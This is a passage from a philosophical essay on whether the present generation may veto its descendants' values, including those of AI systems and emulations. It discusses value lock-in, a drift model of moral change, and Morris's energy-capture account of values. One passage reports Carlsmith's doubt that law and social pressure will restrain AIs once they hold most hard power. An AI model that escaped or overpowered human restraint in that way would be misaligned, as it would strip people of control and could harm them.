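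Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make our values more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would. If somebody could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would see that preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this answer assumes that reason drove the change in values, and Hanson denies that it played much of a role. He thinks the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflecting, and that we should follow their example in deciding how much to control our descendants' values. Carlsmith observes that this sounds like a way to end up horrified by our descendants. He also wonders how hard the Greeks tried to shape later values, and how far they succeeded.

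I find this convincing as an answer to the argument from gladness, but it doesn't remove the feeling behind the fairness version. Carlsmith says the thought of controlling what future people value still makes him uncomfortable, even when he stipulates that their values would horrify him.

### Reasons to hold back anyway

A man at the back of a queue has a reason to push in, but the queue is still fair. Similarly, our ancestors had a reason to veto our values, but that doesn't show they were entitled to a veto. The man can see what the queue is for, though, and someone who is expected to let values he detests shape the future needs a comparable explanation of why he should.

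Hanson's explanation is that a veto would take a lot of power. He argued in 2012 that to keep unapproved values out of AI, either every team building it would have to agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed would have to use them and then stop all the others. He doubts that this is feasible and distrusts the concentration of power that even an attempt would need. That is a good reason to fear a worldwide veto, but this danger has to be weighed against how bad the unapproved values would be. The argument hardly applies to a firm that scraps one of its own designs.

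In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano appeals to cooperation to argue that changing society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals or God, would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a 2026 post, quotes his reasons at length. People with different values can each work to enlarge the pie or to take a larger share of it, and all of them would much prefer a world in which everyone enlarged it. Christiano compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Would you betray an exact copy of yourself made a few seconds ago? If not, how long would the copy have to live apart from you before you did? He says he would often cooperate even with no realistic hope of getting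 anything back.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives a numerical example of the gains from cooperation. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature, including its suffering, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering even if most habitats are lost. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning full control, which is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Fighting then has an expected value of 50 for each side. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, each side might get a guaranteed 60.

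Generations can't make that kind of bargain. Tomasik himself says that compromises reflect power, and people not yet born have none. Our ancestors can't reward us for accepting our descendants' values either, and they did us no favour that we ought to pass on. If Hanson is right about how they would have voted, they let our values come about because they couldn't foresee them or couldn't stop them.

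Christiano's remaining arguments don't need a partner. One is his appeal to a veil of ignorance, behind which you choose a rule without knowing whose values you will have. Someone equally likely to hold any of the island's three sets of values can expect 14 points under the veto, about 15.3 if nobody interferes and about 16.7 if the second generation persuades the third, so he would reject the veto. But suppose the third generation would take up something cruel instead of opening shops on Sunday, and its period is worth −30 by the other two sets of values. He can then expect −6 points if nobody interferes, so he would choose the veto. The veil therefore supports restraint towards values that are merely foreign to us, but not towards sufficiently terrible ones.

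Restraint is also difficult in practice because a generation isn't a single agent. If its scrupulous members refuse to influence what comes next, they leave that influence to its unscrupulous members. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* thinks something similar happens in real life, where the biggest winners are people who grab as much pie as they can while persuading everyone else that it is virtuous to enlarge it.

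In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues against letting any one age decide which values last. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes his definition of value lock-in, an event that makes a single value system, or set of systems, persist for an extremely long time. According to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, the book's historical case starts from the moral blindness of past societies, as Williams's does, and adds that values can last. Confucianism was a fairly obscure school before it rose under China's Han dynasty, and then stayed influential for over a thousand years. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make values last far longer, since software doesn't age and can be copied exactly. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned that if we lock in today's best guesses, we risk never correcting some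 errors we can't yet see.

This argument works even on people who don't care about fairness between generations. Anyone who would want their mistakes corrected has a reason not to make their present opinions permanent. Carlsmith agrees that steering the future doesn't have to mean making today's values permanent, because we would want to leave room for progress that we would endorse on reflection.

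But MacAskill's argument doesn't imply that we should leave our descendants alone. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson 2022), he says that under an entirely laissez-faire approach, cultural evolution would decide the future, and the ideologies with the greatest military power would suppress the rest. He wants a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, and suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He calls this the lock-in paradox, because we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition in this way could itself freeze values, and would probably do so much sooner than competition would.

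A rule that forbids every generation to veto its descendants' values also binds our descendants. If they would fix their own values for everyone after them, they would break the rule, and stopping them would protect the generations that followed. So even someone who firmly accepts the fairness version of the argument might have grounds to block some future values.

### What the rule forbids

Ordinary teaching doesn't break the rule. Nobody can bring up a child without passing on values, and hardly anyone thinks their great-grandparents wronged them by teaching the family to keep promises. Hanson accepts that we teach children values, but notes that we are often revolted by the idea of children so committed to a teaching that they can no longer question it. Teaching of that kind does break the rule, because it lets teachers veto any value their pupils might later adopt.

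Persuasion leaves the decision to the person who hears the argument, so an essay that argues for a day of rest takes nothing away from grandchildren who are free to disagree with it. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann makes a related point against Christiano, whom he summarises as claiming that spreading values is often a zero-sum game. Baumann thinks advocacy can help people towards the views they would endorse on reflection, which is good for nearly every value system. Only simply promoting one's own values raises a problem of cooperation, and even that is rarely zero-sum, since few value systems are exact opposites.

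It is less clear whether declining to create certain descendants is unfair to them. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment argues that if choosing a friendly AI design cruelly prevents an unfriendly AI from existing, then choosing the unfriendly design is just as cruel to the friendly AI.

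The island's first generation might try the same defence, since nobody ever holds the values it vetoes. But the island will have grandchildren whatever the elders do, and the elders restrict what those grandchildren may come to think. A couple who decide against having children restrict nobody in this way. When somebody designs a mind, choosing who exists and choosing what they value can be a single choice, so the rule applies much less. Carlsmith notes that present-day AI training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, and that it raises a more serious worry about brainwashing. A firm that declines to build something also differs from a government that prevents everyone else from building it, because the government has to use force against people who already exist.

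The rule properly applies to forcible prevention, such as laws that no later generation can repeal and punishments for anyone who adopts the new values.

The fairness rule doesn't forbid force against descendants who would kill or rob people now alive. Few of us would have objected if our ancestors had stopped us from murdering them, so the same rule lets us stop our descendants from murdering us. Carlsmith says that liberal tolerance "has never been a blank check", and that if a man who likes murder gains power, you may try to control him. Hanson isn't defending murder either. Carlsmith reads him as expecting law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but doubts that they will once the AIs have most of the hard power. We can learn little about this from history because, as a commenter on Hanson's 2012 piece observed, people have not typically had both the ability and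 the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

This exception should cover harm but not disappointment. People do care about what happens after their death. One commenter on *Value Deathism* points out that nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life on condition that torturers seize their family a minute after they die. But if every frustrated hope for the future counted as a harm, our ancestors could have claimed the exception against us, and the rule would forbid nothing.

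Descendants who would harm only one another are a more difficult case. If the Romans had been able to prevent every later society from keeping slaves, few people now would resent it. The rule forbids only the kinds of veto that we would have rejected, so it seems to leave us free to prevent similar cruelties in the future. But we welcome the Roman veto because we agree with it, and a later generation of contented slave-owners would not agree with ours. Forbidding all vetoes would protect those slave-owners. If we forbid only the vetoes we would have rejected, we are relying on our own values, and the ancestor-condemnation argument was supposed to show that our condemnation based on those values carries little weight.

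## Did values improve, or only come closer to ours?

Many people reject the comparison with our ancestors because they think past changes in values were mostly improvements. On this view, our ancestors would have been wrong to condemn our values because ours are better than theirs, but we could still be right to condemn our descendants' values if the next changes are for the worse.

Values seem to have improved in many ways. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that many cultures used to celebrate aggressive war, such as Alexander the Great's conquests. The historical books of the Bible seem to celebrate mass killing, and Julius Caesar's mass killings only slightly damaged his reputation. Today most people condemn slavery, genocide and wars of conquest, and more cultures than before recognise the rights of women, workers, children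 and gay people.

Schwitzgebel also gives the sceptic's reply that people naturally find the moral views of their own time closer to the truth than earlier ones. Livy would have seen the same history as a decline.

### Why the past seems to lead up to us

Values would seem to have been approaching ours even if they had only drifted at random, as a simple model shows. Suppose that values vary along k independent dimensions, such as how much people care about obedience, mercy or family. At each time step, every dimension moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has variance s² (the average of the squared change). The variances of independent changes add, so after n steps the expected squared change on one dimension is n·s². Squared distances also add across dimensions, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the expected squared distance between two eras n steps apart is n·k·s².

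With ten dimensions and a variance of 1 per century in each, the expected squared distance is 10 after one century and 50 after five. A historian who measured each era's squared distance from present values would expect to find 50 for 1526, 40 for 1626, and so on down to 0 for today. That looks like five centuries of steady progress, although values in the model drift in no particular direction. A historian in 1526 would have seen earlier centuries approach his own values in the same way. He would have expected our values to be at 50, as far from his as those of people in 1026.

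The formula gives the same answer forwards and backwards, so if values only drift, our descendants in 2526 would be as far from us as people in 1526 were. It also shows why people shouldn't extend the apparent trend. In each of the last five centuries, values moved on average a fifth of the way from where they stood in 1526 to where they stand now, but they have no tendency to keep moving in that direction over the next century.

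Values may also have a steady trend. If they shift by a constant amount m at every step, in addition to the random changes, the shift adds n²·|m|² to the expected squared distance. The table uses a shift with |m|² = 1 per century.

| Centuries from the present, back or forward | Drift alone | Drift with a steady shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 |

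These figures, too, are the same in both directions, and they would be the same if the shift ran the opposite way. Measuring only distance from the present therefore can't distinguish a steady improvement from a steady decline. A careful historian might notice that the squared distance grew more than proportionally with time, which would suggest a trend. But there is only one history to measure, and with drift alone the squared distance after five centuries is typically about 22 above or below its average of 50, so a measured value of 75 wouldn't be very surprising.

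The model doesn't show that values have drifted. We would see the values of past eras move closer to ours over time whether values had drifted or truly improved, so this pattern is little evidence for one over the other, just as we learn little from the condemnation of a generation that condemns nearly everything.

### Schwitzgebel's test

We may learn more from the path that values took than from their distance from the present. To describe that path, Schwitzgebel imagines 26 scales, A to Z, each running from −1 to +1. A society might put racial equality at +0.8 if its members think it a great good, or at −0.3 if they think people should favour their own race. It might put purity at +0.4 if they care about avoiding "impure" sexual practices, but would put it at 0 if they regard such rules as a matter of taste.

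According to what Schwitzgebel calls Random Walk Theory, societies move randomly along these scales and endorse whatever position they have reached. Under Arc of History Theory, values tend to improve, though slowly and with setbacks. If the best position on scale A is +0.8, a society that starts near it should stay there or soon return. One that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, then to −0.1, slip back to −0.2 and go on to +0.2.

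Arc of History Theory predicts that some positions are "magnetic" and that different societies move towards them. Random Walk Theory predicts that no position is hard to leave, and that trends soon die out or run in opposite directions in different societies. To test the theories, Schwitzgebel suggests surveying the moral values of many cultures over several centuries, or preferably millennia. Researchers would check, for example, whether rules about sexual purity have loosened almost everywhere or come and go, and whether societies that have adopted democracy or rejected the worst kinds of racism seldom turn back. He only outlines the test and says it would be difficult to do well.

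One difficulty is that literate men wrote most of what survives from the distant past, and they seldom recorded their servants' views on values such as obedience. Another is that someone alive today has to choose which values to measure. A researcher who includes racial equality but leaves out reverence for ancestors is more likely to find a trend over time, and to find that it ends near our own values.

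Another difficulty is that societies influence each other. If five societies drift independently, the chance that all five move in the same direction on a given scale is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so they should agree by luck on one or two of the 26 scales. If trade and conquest have linked the five so closely that they behave like only two independent societies, the chance rises to 1 in 2, and they should agree on 13. A few European empires ruled or traded with much of the world in recent centuries, so agreement in that period is weaker evidence against drift than the number of countries suggests.

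An anonymous reader of Schwitzgebel's post argued that a random walk with momentum, meaning one that tends to continue in its current direction, will look like an arc even though its direction was set by chance alone. For example, if each generation has a 90% chance of continuing in the previous one's direction, an average run lasts ten generations, or about 250 years. That is roughly the time since the first abolitionist societies met. Schwitzgebel agreed and said this was why he preferred to compare trends between cultures rather than within one. He added that it would help to have a model of how long momentum usually lasts, like those for the stock market.

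A clear survey result could count heavily against drift, but it couldn't distinguish a trend towards better values from a trend towards values that win. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that history may have an arc that isn't moral, because capitalism wins. Another reader proposed that large cooperating groups outcompete small ones, so solidarity spreads from clans to tribes, nations and finally humanity. On either theory, researchers would find magnetic values and lasting trends. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that values improved in the past but will merely be selected in the future.

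### Agreement between societies

Some philosophers treat agreement between societies as a sign of moral truth. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) is a dialogue about one of them, Michael Huemer. One speaker argues that Western countries converged on a few values, including the emancipation of slaves, freedom of speech and decolonisation, and that these values fit together. The other replies that the West has spent fifty years giving up colonies after five hundred years of acquiring them. She says that in 1750 the same reasoning would have shown that colonialism was an objective moral truth.

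Her example is a good one because European countries did converge on colonialism. They copied each other, competed with each other and had similar ships and guns. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a view is right when the parties didn't reach it independently, just as two pupils' matching exam answers are less convincing if they shared a desk.

Societies with no contact can also converge for a reason unrelated to moral insight. Hanson's *Staying Like Foragers* attributes much of the modern outlook to wealth, because rich and safe people feel free to adopt the egalitarian habits of foragers, which come more naturally to humans than those of farmers. If he is right, any society that grew rich would tend to move toward those habits, whether or not its members had learned anything about right and wrong.

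Convergence would be better evidence of improvement if it occurred between societies that had little contact and differed in wealth, technology and religion. There are some ancient examples, such as the versions of the golden rule in Confucius and the Gospels. But most of these involve old and widely shared principles, so they can't show that the changes of the last three centuries were improvements.

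### Corrected mistakes and the people affected

Anyone can recognise the correction of a factual error as an improvement, whatever their values, but such corrections can't show that values have improved. If a magistrate in 1650 had stopped hanging women for witchcraft because he learned that disease had killed the cattle they were blamed for, he would have changed his beliefs but kept his values.

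Some factual errors also serve values that people don't admit to. A planter who believed that enslaved people couldn't look after themselves had an obvious motive for believing it, because it gave him an excuse for slavery. If someone had refuted him, he might have looked for another excuse.

The people a change affects can give better evidence than later generations, whose upbringing taught them to approve of it. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and later described it in his autobiography, wanted his freedom before the law changed, and he didn't need twenty-first-century values to want it. Enslaved people ran away wherever there was slavery, while free people seldom sold themselves into it except under pressure from hunger or debt.

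His testimony shows that slavery was bad for him, but not that abolition was better overall. Showing that requires weighing his gain against his owner's loss, and people of different eras weighed them very differently. Relying on testimony also favours those who can speak or run. Animals can't testify, and neither can people who died before the change.

In *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle*, Hanson argues that people should stop treating conscience as direct evidence about morality. The ancients consulted their consciences, he says, but they also considered custom, how much happiness or suffering a moral position caused, and the success of the societies that held it. Happiness and suffering are closely related to what Douglass reported. The success of societies is a worse sign of moral progress. Colonialism was successful for centuries, and success may only show which values help a society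 grow or conquer.

Hanson also observes that modern people give extra weight to moral positions that support a story of progress. This makes the story poor evidence that values improved. If people adopt a new value partly because it looks like the next step forward, history will come to look like progress even if its initial direction was arbitrary.

### Benefits and changes of custom

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks values have improved in some respects and changed without direction in others. He observes that in the clearest examples of moral progress, society treats some people better than it used to. He thinks almost everyone in history would agree that it is better to free a slave who would benefit from freedom, if society lost nothing by it. Defenders of slavery therefore had to claim either that slaves were better off as they were, which was nearly always false, or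 that slavery benefited other people enough to justify it.

Armstrong finds no such direction in a second group of values. Many people of the past would be horrified that we don't see our second cousins every two weeks, and that we gossip about celebrities instead of our neighbours. They might admit that our courts are fairer than duels and still despise us for letting officials defend our honour. Cultures also differ in how they balance honesty with tact, or pride with humility, and Armstrong sees no reason to think these balances are getting better. He hopes the improvements in the first group will continue, but expects the values in the second to keep moving away from ours.

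If Armstrong is right, people who talk of moral progress and those who talk of drift have each looked at part of the evidence. The ancestor-condemnation argument would also apply differently to progress and drift. Our ancestors would have been wrong to condemn the abolition of slavery, but their complaint about second cousins would be as valid as ours about our descendants' family lives.

The computer scientist Wei Dai doubted both halves of the division. He suggested that family ties did not weaken simply through drift. Strong local loyalties can hinder wider cooperation, as in nepotism and organised crime, so cultural evolution would have favoured societies that loosened them. This leaves open whether people were right to care less about their relatives, because a change can have a cause and a steady direction without being an improvement.

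His other objection is more damaging. He argued that if there are no moral facts, slavery and racism were also values that people held for their own sake, since slave owners cared more about their own welfare than about their slaves', and racists cared more about their own race. He quoted Southern writers from around the time of the American Civil War, one of whom claimed that nothing mattered more to a poor white man than the rank his colour gave him. A society that gives up such values loses something its members used to care about, just as it does when people stop visiting their cousins, and we welcome the first loss and regret the second only because of our own values.

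Armstrong replied that people who value family ties usually think them good for other families too, and he saw nothing comparable in slavery. He conceded that people could value racism for its own sake. The difference he describes is real, since a slave owner doesn't want everyone to be owned. But a man who believes in a natural order of masters and servants may think it good for everybody, including the servants.

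Armstrong's question about the slave gets wide agreement partly because he assumes that nobody loses anything. Another reader pointed out that the owner always loses the use of the slave. Some of that agreement remains even when the owner's loss is counted. Suppose slavery takes 10 units of welfare from the slave and gives the owner 1. Abolition then looks better to anyone who gives the slave's welfare more than a tenth of the weight they give the owner's. That includes many people whose values are far from ours, such as an aristocrat who thinks a gentleman matters five times as much as a labourer.

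The numbers are invented, and the calculation won't persuade someone who gives the slave no weight at all or who values hierarchy for its own sake. But it shows how we can call some changes improvements without relying on the exact values we hold now. The more moralities a judgment holds under, the less it depends on resemblance to our own values. The judgment that abolition was an improvement holds under many moralities, but whether the decline of family visits was one depends almost entirely on how much someone cares about family and about being left alone.

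### What informed ancestors would have accepted

If people of the past would have accepted our values once they knew what we know, that would be good evidence that values improved. In *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, a blog post from October, Hanson (2026) imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 our technology and wealth and the facts people have discovered since, but no contact with anyone alive today. They keep their values and change only what they do. Hanson thinks they would give up many of their habits but still behave quite differently from us, and he takes the remaining difference as a measure of how much values have changed since 1700.

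Hanson offers no data for this judgement, but it is plausible. If it is right, correcting factual errors can't account for everything that has changed. But the experiment doesn't show what the visitors would conclude if they reconsidered their values, because Hanson stipulates that they keep them. To learn whether they had reason to accept ours, he would have to let them argue for fifty years and hear from people such as Douglass.

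A few historical cases come closer to this experiment. John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s and published a pamphlet against the trade in 1788. He had seen more of it than most abolitionists, and he began with the values of his time. But opinion also moved the other way. Many slaveholders of Thomas Jefferson's generation had called slavery an evil, and in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it a positive good. Newton's change of mind is some evidence that informed people of the past could come to share our view, but a list of similar cases would prove little without a count of the people who came to support slavery.

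Hanson's post also suggests how people could come to believe in moral discoveries that nobody has made. Suppose that rising wealth, smaller families and tougher competition for education lead elite parents to spend more time with their children. Psychologists have found that people tend to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, so onlookers conclude that these parents have realised how important it is to be with one's children, and copy them. The elite parents see this and take it as a sign that they were right. Before long everyone believes that earlier parents neglected their children and that the present generation has learned better.

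Hanson thinks the same thing may have happened with marriage. Couples used to marry young and build their adult lives together, which he calls cornerstone marriage. In capstone marriage, they finish their education and establish themselves before marrying. More years of education would have been enough to start the change among elites, and other people then came to see late marriage as mature and responsible. He notes that hardly anyone seems to have campaigned for the change.

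He presents this as a hypothesis, and it fits abolition less well than marriage, since abolitionists spent decades openly attacking a practice that made people rich. But if it holds for even some changes, the feeling of having discovered a moral truth is not evidence of progress in those cases, because imitation would produce the same feeling.

### Lewis on development and innovation

C. S. Lewis offers another way to judge whether people of the past had reason to accept a change. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he uses the word Tao for the traditional morality that he believes all civilisations broadly share, including duties to parents, children and strangers. He allows that this morality can develop, but only from within. He contrasts a poet who loves his mother tongue and changes it in its own spirit with a theorist who would alter its idiom and spelling for commercial convenience.

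According to Lewis, a legitimate reformer shows that a rule conflicts with another that its defenders admit is more fundamental, or that it fails to express the judgement it is meant to express. An innovator discards every rule except one he likes, and has no authority for keeping that one. Lewis gives the golden rule as an example of a real advance. Someone who accepts that he shouldn't do to others what he wouldn't want done to him can see "do as you would be done by" as an extension of the same idea, even if he finds it too demanding. Nietzsche's ethics is Lewis's example of mere innovation. According to the LitCharts study guide to *The Abolition of Man*, a person can accept Nietzsche only by first accepting that value judgements have no basis at all.

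Carlsmith finds it unclear what arguing "within the Tao" requires. It could mean only that moral argument must give some provisional weight to people's moral intuitions, which few would dispute. But at times Lewis seems to treat all of traditional morality as having absolute authority, and to say that only people who have absorbed its spirit from childhood may change it. On the stricter reading, the test comes close to letting the defenders of a custom decide who may criticise it.

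Abolition counts as development on the more moderate reading. Abolitionists asked "Am I not a man and a brother?", and Christian slave owners already believed that all people descend from Adam and that they should treat others as they would wish to be treated. They therefore had a reason, by their own standards, to free their slaves. But defenders of slavery also appealed to Christian beliefs, pointing out that the biblical patriarchs kept slaves and that Paul told slaves to obey. Abolition counts as development only if the golden rule is more fundamental than these passages. Many owners would have granted that in general, which is why so many insisted that their slaves were a special case.

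Assisted dying is harder to classify. Its supporters appeal to mercy, which traditional moralities have always praised, and may add that we don't let a dog suffer as we let a dying man suffer. Opponents appeal to the rule against killing the innocent, which is just as old. To them, the supporters are pushing one rule to an extreme at the expense of the others, as Lewis accuses innovators of doing. The supporters can answer that the rule against killing exists to protect people from those who would harm them, so it doesn't apply to someone who asks for help to die. Both sides argue from inside the tradition, and Lewis's test can't settle the dispute because they disagree about which rule is more fundamental.

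The test is also limited because people can extend a morality from within and make it worse. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas argued that if rulers may justly execute forgers, who corrupt money, they may even more justly execute heretics, who corrupt the faith on which the life of the soul depends. Anyone who shared his premises could recognise the conclusion as an extension of their own beliefs. So if a change passes Lewis's test, people had some reason to accept it at the time, but whether it was an improvement also depends on whether their values were good to begin with.

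Even so, the test is useful because it doesn't take our own values as the standard, and because we can apply it to the future as well as the past. An em might defend ending a copy by arguing that it loses only an hour, just as people today do when they accept sedatives that erase an hour of surgery from their memory. We could consider that argument and perhaps reject it because the patient wakes up and the copy doesn't. But if firms stopped copying the ems who minded, the custom could spread even though nobody was convinced by the argument.

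## What caused past changes in values

People who trust past changes in values but fear future ones usually assume the two have different causes. They credit the abolition of slavery to better reasons, and they expect selection to shape the values of ems or AI systems. But selection may have shaped our values too. If it did, either selection can lead to good values or ours are not as good as we think.

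### How farming made rank respectable

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that selection shaped people's values all along. He starts with a Greek village in 1982, where he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man said she didn't have a donkey. Morris wants to explain both the answer and his own surprise at it.

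He argues that people have had three systems of values over the past 20,000 years, one for each main way of getting energy. The amount of energy people capture largely determines how many can live together. Group size favours some forms of social organisation over others, and the values that suit those forms spread.

One example is the acceptance of hierarchy. Foragers capture about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, according to Danaher's summary of the book for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. They spend most of their time with two to eight close relatives and keep moving, so nobody can pile up much property. If a man tries to give orders, the others mock him, shun him or, in extreme cases, drive him out.

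Farmers captured up to 30,000 kilocalories, enough to feed empires of millions. All that labour had to be coordinated, and a society that obeyed its rulers could raise a bigger army than one that didn't. The typical farming society had a king, often believed to be a god, with an aristocracy below him and a mass of peasants and forced labourers at the bottom. People came to believe that some of them were kings and others slaves by nature, an idea that Morris calls the Old Deal. Rebels usually accused a particular king of breaking the deal and wanted a better king.

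By the 1970s, people in the industrial West were each capturing over 230,000 kilocalories of energy a day. Industry needs workers who can change jobs and learn new ones, and a country that reserves its offices for noble families wastes most of its talent. Machines made muscle less important, and contraception let women limit how many children they had. Rank by birth and rule by men lost much of their support, although people still tolerated a good deal of wealth inequality.

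| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy captured (kcal per person per day) | about 5,000 | up to 30,000 | over 230,000 |
| Inequality of wealth (Gini coefficient, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible) | 0.25 on average | 0.48 on average | 0.25 to 0.35, the range Morris thinks most sustainable |
| Attitude to political rank | hostile | accepting | hostile in principle |
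| Attitude to violence between individuals | tolerant | less tolerant | very intolerant |

Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that, on this account, tolerance of violence falls at each stage, while tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then falls. Foragers are therefore closer to us in their attitude to rank than the farmers who lived long after them, and would understand why people today make jokes about their bosses.

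Morris argues that where steep hierarchies helped to produce large and efficient populations, the societies that moved towards them did better than the rest. The Humanist's review of his book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* quotes him as saying that energy capture never "made anyone adopt hierarchy". His best evidence is that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and kings and forced labour repeatedly followed, which neither luck nor a single persuasive argument explains well.

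The evidence is weaker for the third stage. The industrial revolution happened only once, and industrial countries have influenced each other too much for their agreement about democracy to be strong evidence. The Humanist's reviewer notes that Norway and Russia both grew prosperous on fossil fuels but ended up with very different politics. Kasabov adds in another review, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, that despots still rule much of the world outside the West.

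### Athens, Sungir and Kenya

The classicist Richard Seaford, one of four commentators who reply to Morris in his book, objects that classical Athens was both a farming society and a democracy, and that it can't be dismissed as a minor qualification. In his summary, Danaher gives the usual answer that Athenian democracy was for free men who owned land and slaves, and that Athens was an unusual trading port in a world of farmers.

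Foragers are an awkward case too. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Morris describes graves at Sungir, north-east of Moscow, where people were buried in costumes sewn with thousands of bone and tooth beads, beside mammoth tusks that had taken hundreds of hours to straighten. He says archaeologists would assume they had found a powerful chief and his family if the graves dated from 2000 BC, but they are 32,000 years old. Danaher explains such exceptions by local abundance, which lets foragers settle and accumulate wealth.

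These explanations are reasonable, and a theory about tendencies can have exceptions. But if trade explains why Athens is an exception and plentiful food explains why Sungir is, energy capture determines less than Morris suggests. He replies that all scholars simplify and that the only question is how much they need to simplify for a given problem. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, calls this reply flippant and thinks the three types of society obscure more than they clarify.

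Pitetti also criticises a story Morris tells about going to Kenya as a graduate student. He and his companion were determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants, but they found they couldn't manage on their own and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris takes this as evidence that a farming society had pushed him towards farming values. Pitetti answers that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had been relying on poorly paid foreign labour all along without having to see it.

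Whoever is right about Kenya, two students changed their behaviour within weeks because their circumstances had changed, and their values may not have changed at all. Nobody with egalitarian values died out or lost a war, so the story isn't an example of selection. Morris's theory includes both this kind of adjustment and competition between societies, which need separate evidence.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) raises a deeper objection in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, her reply to Morris. She distinguishes the values that a society holds from those that people ought to hold. She argues that moral progress is real, and wonders whether Morris thinks anything has moral value at all. Morris says that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are probably wasting their time, but his history doesn't establish that. Even if he is right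 that obedient farmers outcompeted disobedient ones, that leaves open whether the slaves ought to have obeyed.

### Too few generations

In his review of the book, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson accepts selection as the cause of foraging and farming values but doubts that it explains industrial ones. Foraging lasted for many thousands of generations and farming for a few hundred. People in both stages were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another, and the historical record contains many such replacements. Industry has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, and most people in it have been too rich for a small disadvantage to wipe them out.

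A rough calculation shows how much the number of generations matters. Suppose that 1% of villages honour a chief, and that these villages establish 5% more daughter villages per generation than the others. The ratio of these villages to the rest grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so they need about 94 generations, or some 2,400 years, to reach half of all villages (1.05^94 ≈ 99). After ten generations they make up only 1.6%. To reach half by then, they would need an advantage of about 58% per generation.

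The calculation leaves out copying, which can be much faster than founding new villages. If people in other villages see that the ones with chiefs are winning and appoint chiefs of their own, selection can spread values within a lifetime. But Hanson thinks the evidence suggests a different cause for industrial values. The World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries for decades, shows little sign that successful nations or individuals have replaced unsuccessful ones. Instead, the same people change their values, to a large extent because they grow richer. Falling birth rates are another difficulty for Morris, since having few children is usually a disadvantage in evolutionary competition. Morris replied that the long-term effects are not yet known, and that the rich might still win if they become brain emulations that are copied many times.

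Hanson made a similar point against Huemer, who attributed the convergence of liberal countries to moral truth. *Contra Huemer On Morals* quotes his observation that one of the two main ways in which national values differ is strongly correlated with national wealth. The dialogue illustrates the idea with clothes. Ornate dress used to show that a person was rich, until factories made it cheap. The rich then dressed plainly because ornate dress no longer showed wealth, not because anyone had discovered that plain clothes were objectively correct.

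Even if selection explains why farmers accepted kings, it may not explain why their descendants got rid of them. That weakens the easiest way to defend the symmetry claim, which is to say that values have always changed by selection and will continue to.

### Why Britain gave up slavery

The abolition of slavery is the change in values that people most often credit to reasoning, but Morris explains it economically. Farming families with enough land preferred to work it themselves, so anyone who needed a large workforce tended to use force. Once factories could attract free workers with wages, forced labour became less useful, and manufacturers had little to gain from a class of people who couldn't buy their goods.

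The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when slave-grown sugar was still very profitable, and the planters fought the ban. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The Netherlands was also a rich trading country, but it had no popular antislavery movement comparable to Britain's, and it kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

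MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. 80,000 Hours used his argument to introduce an interview with Christopher Leslie Brown, a Columbia historian who wrote *Moral Capital* (2006), a study of how the British abolition movement began. According to 80,000 Hours, Brown thinks the history of slavery suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable.

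People had long disliked slavery, but they began to organise against it only in the 1780s. Brown attributes this change to the American Revolution. British critics pointed out that American colonists demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British merchants ran the trade. According to the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* episode, the conflict brought together latent feelings, and opposing slavery became a way for Britons to restore their moral standing after the war. If Britain had kept its colonies, the planters of Virginia and South Carolina might have joined those of Jamaica in defending slavery in London.

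On this account, arguments contributed to abolition but were not its only cause. The arguments against slavery were much the same in 1750 as in 1790, but by 1790 a lost war had given many Britons a motive to listen. If abolition depended on that defeat, a society can have good reasons to change for decades without acting on them.

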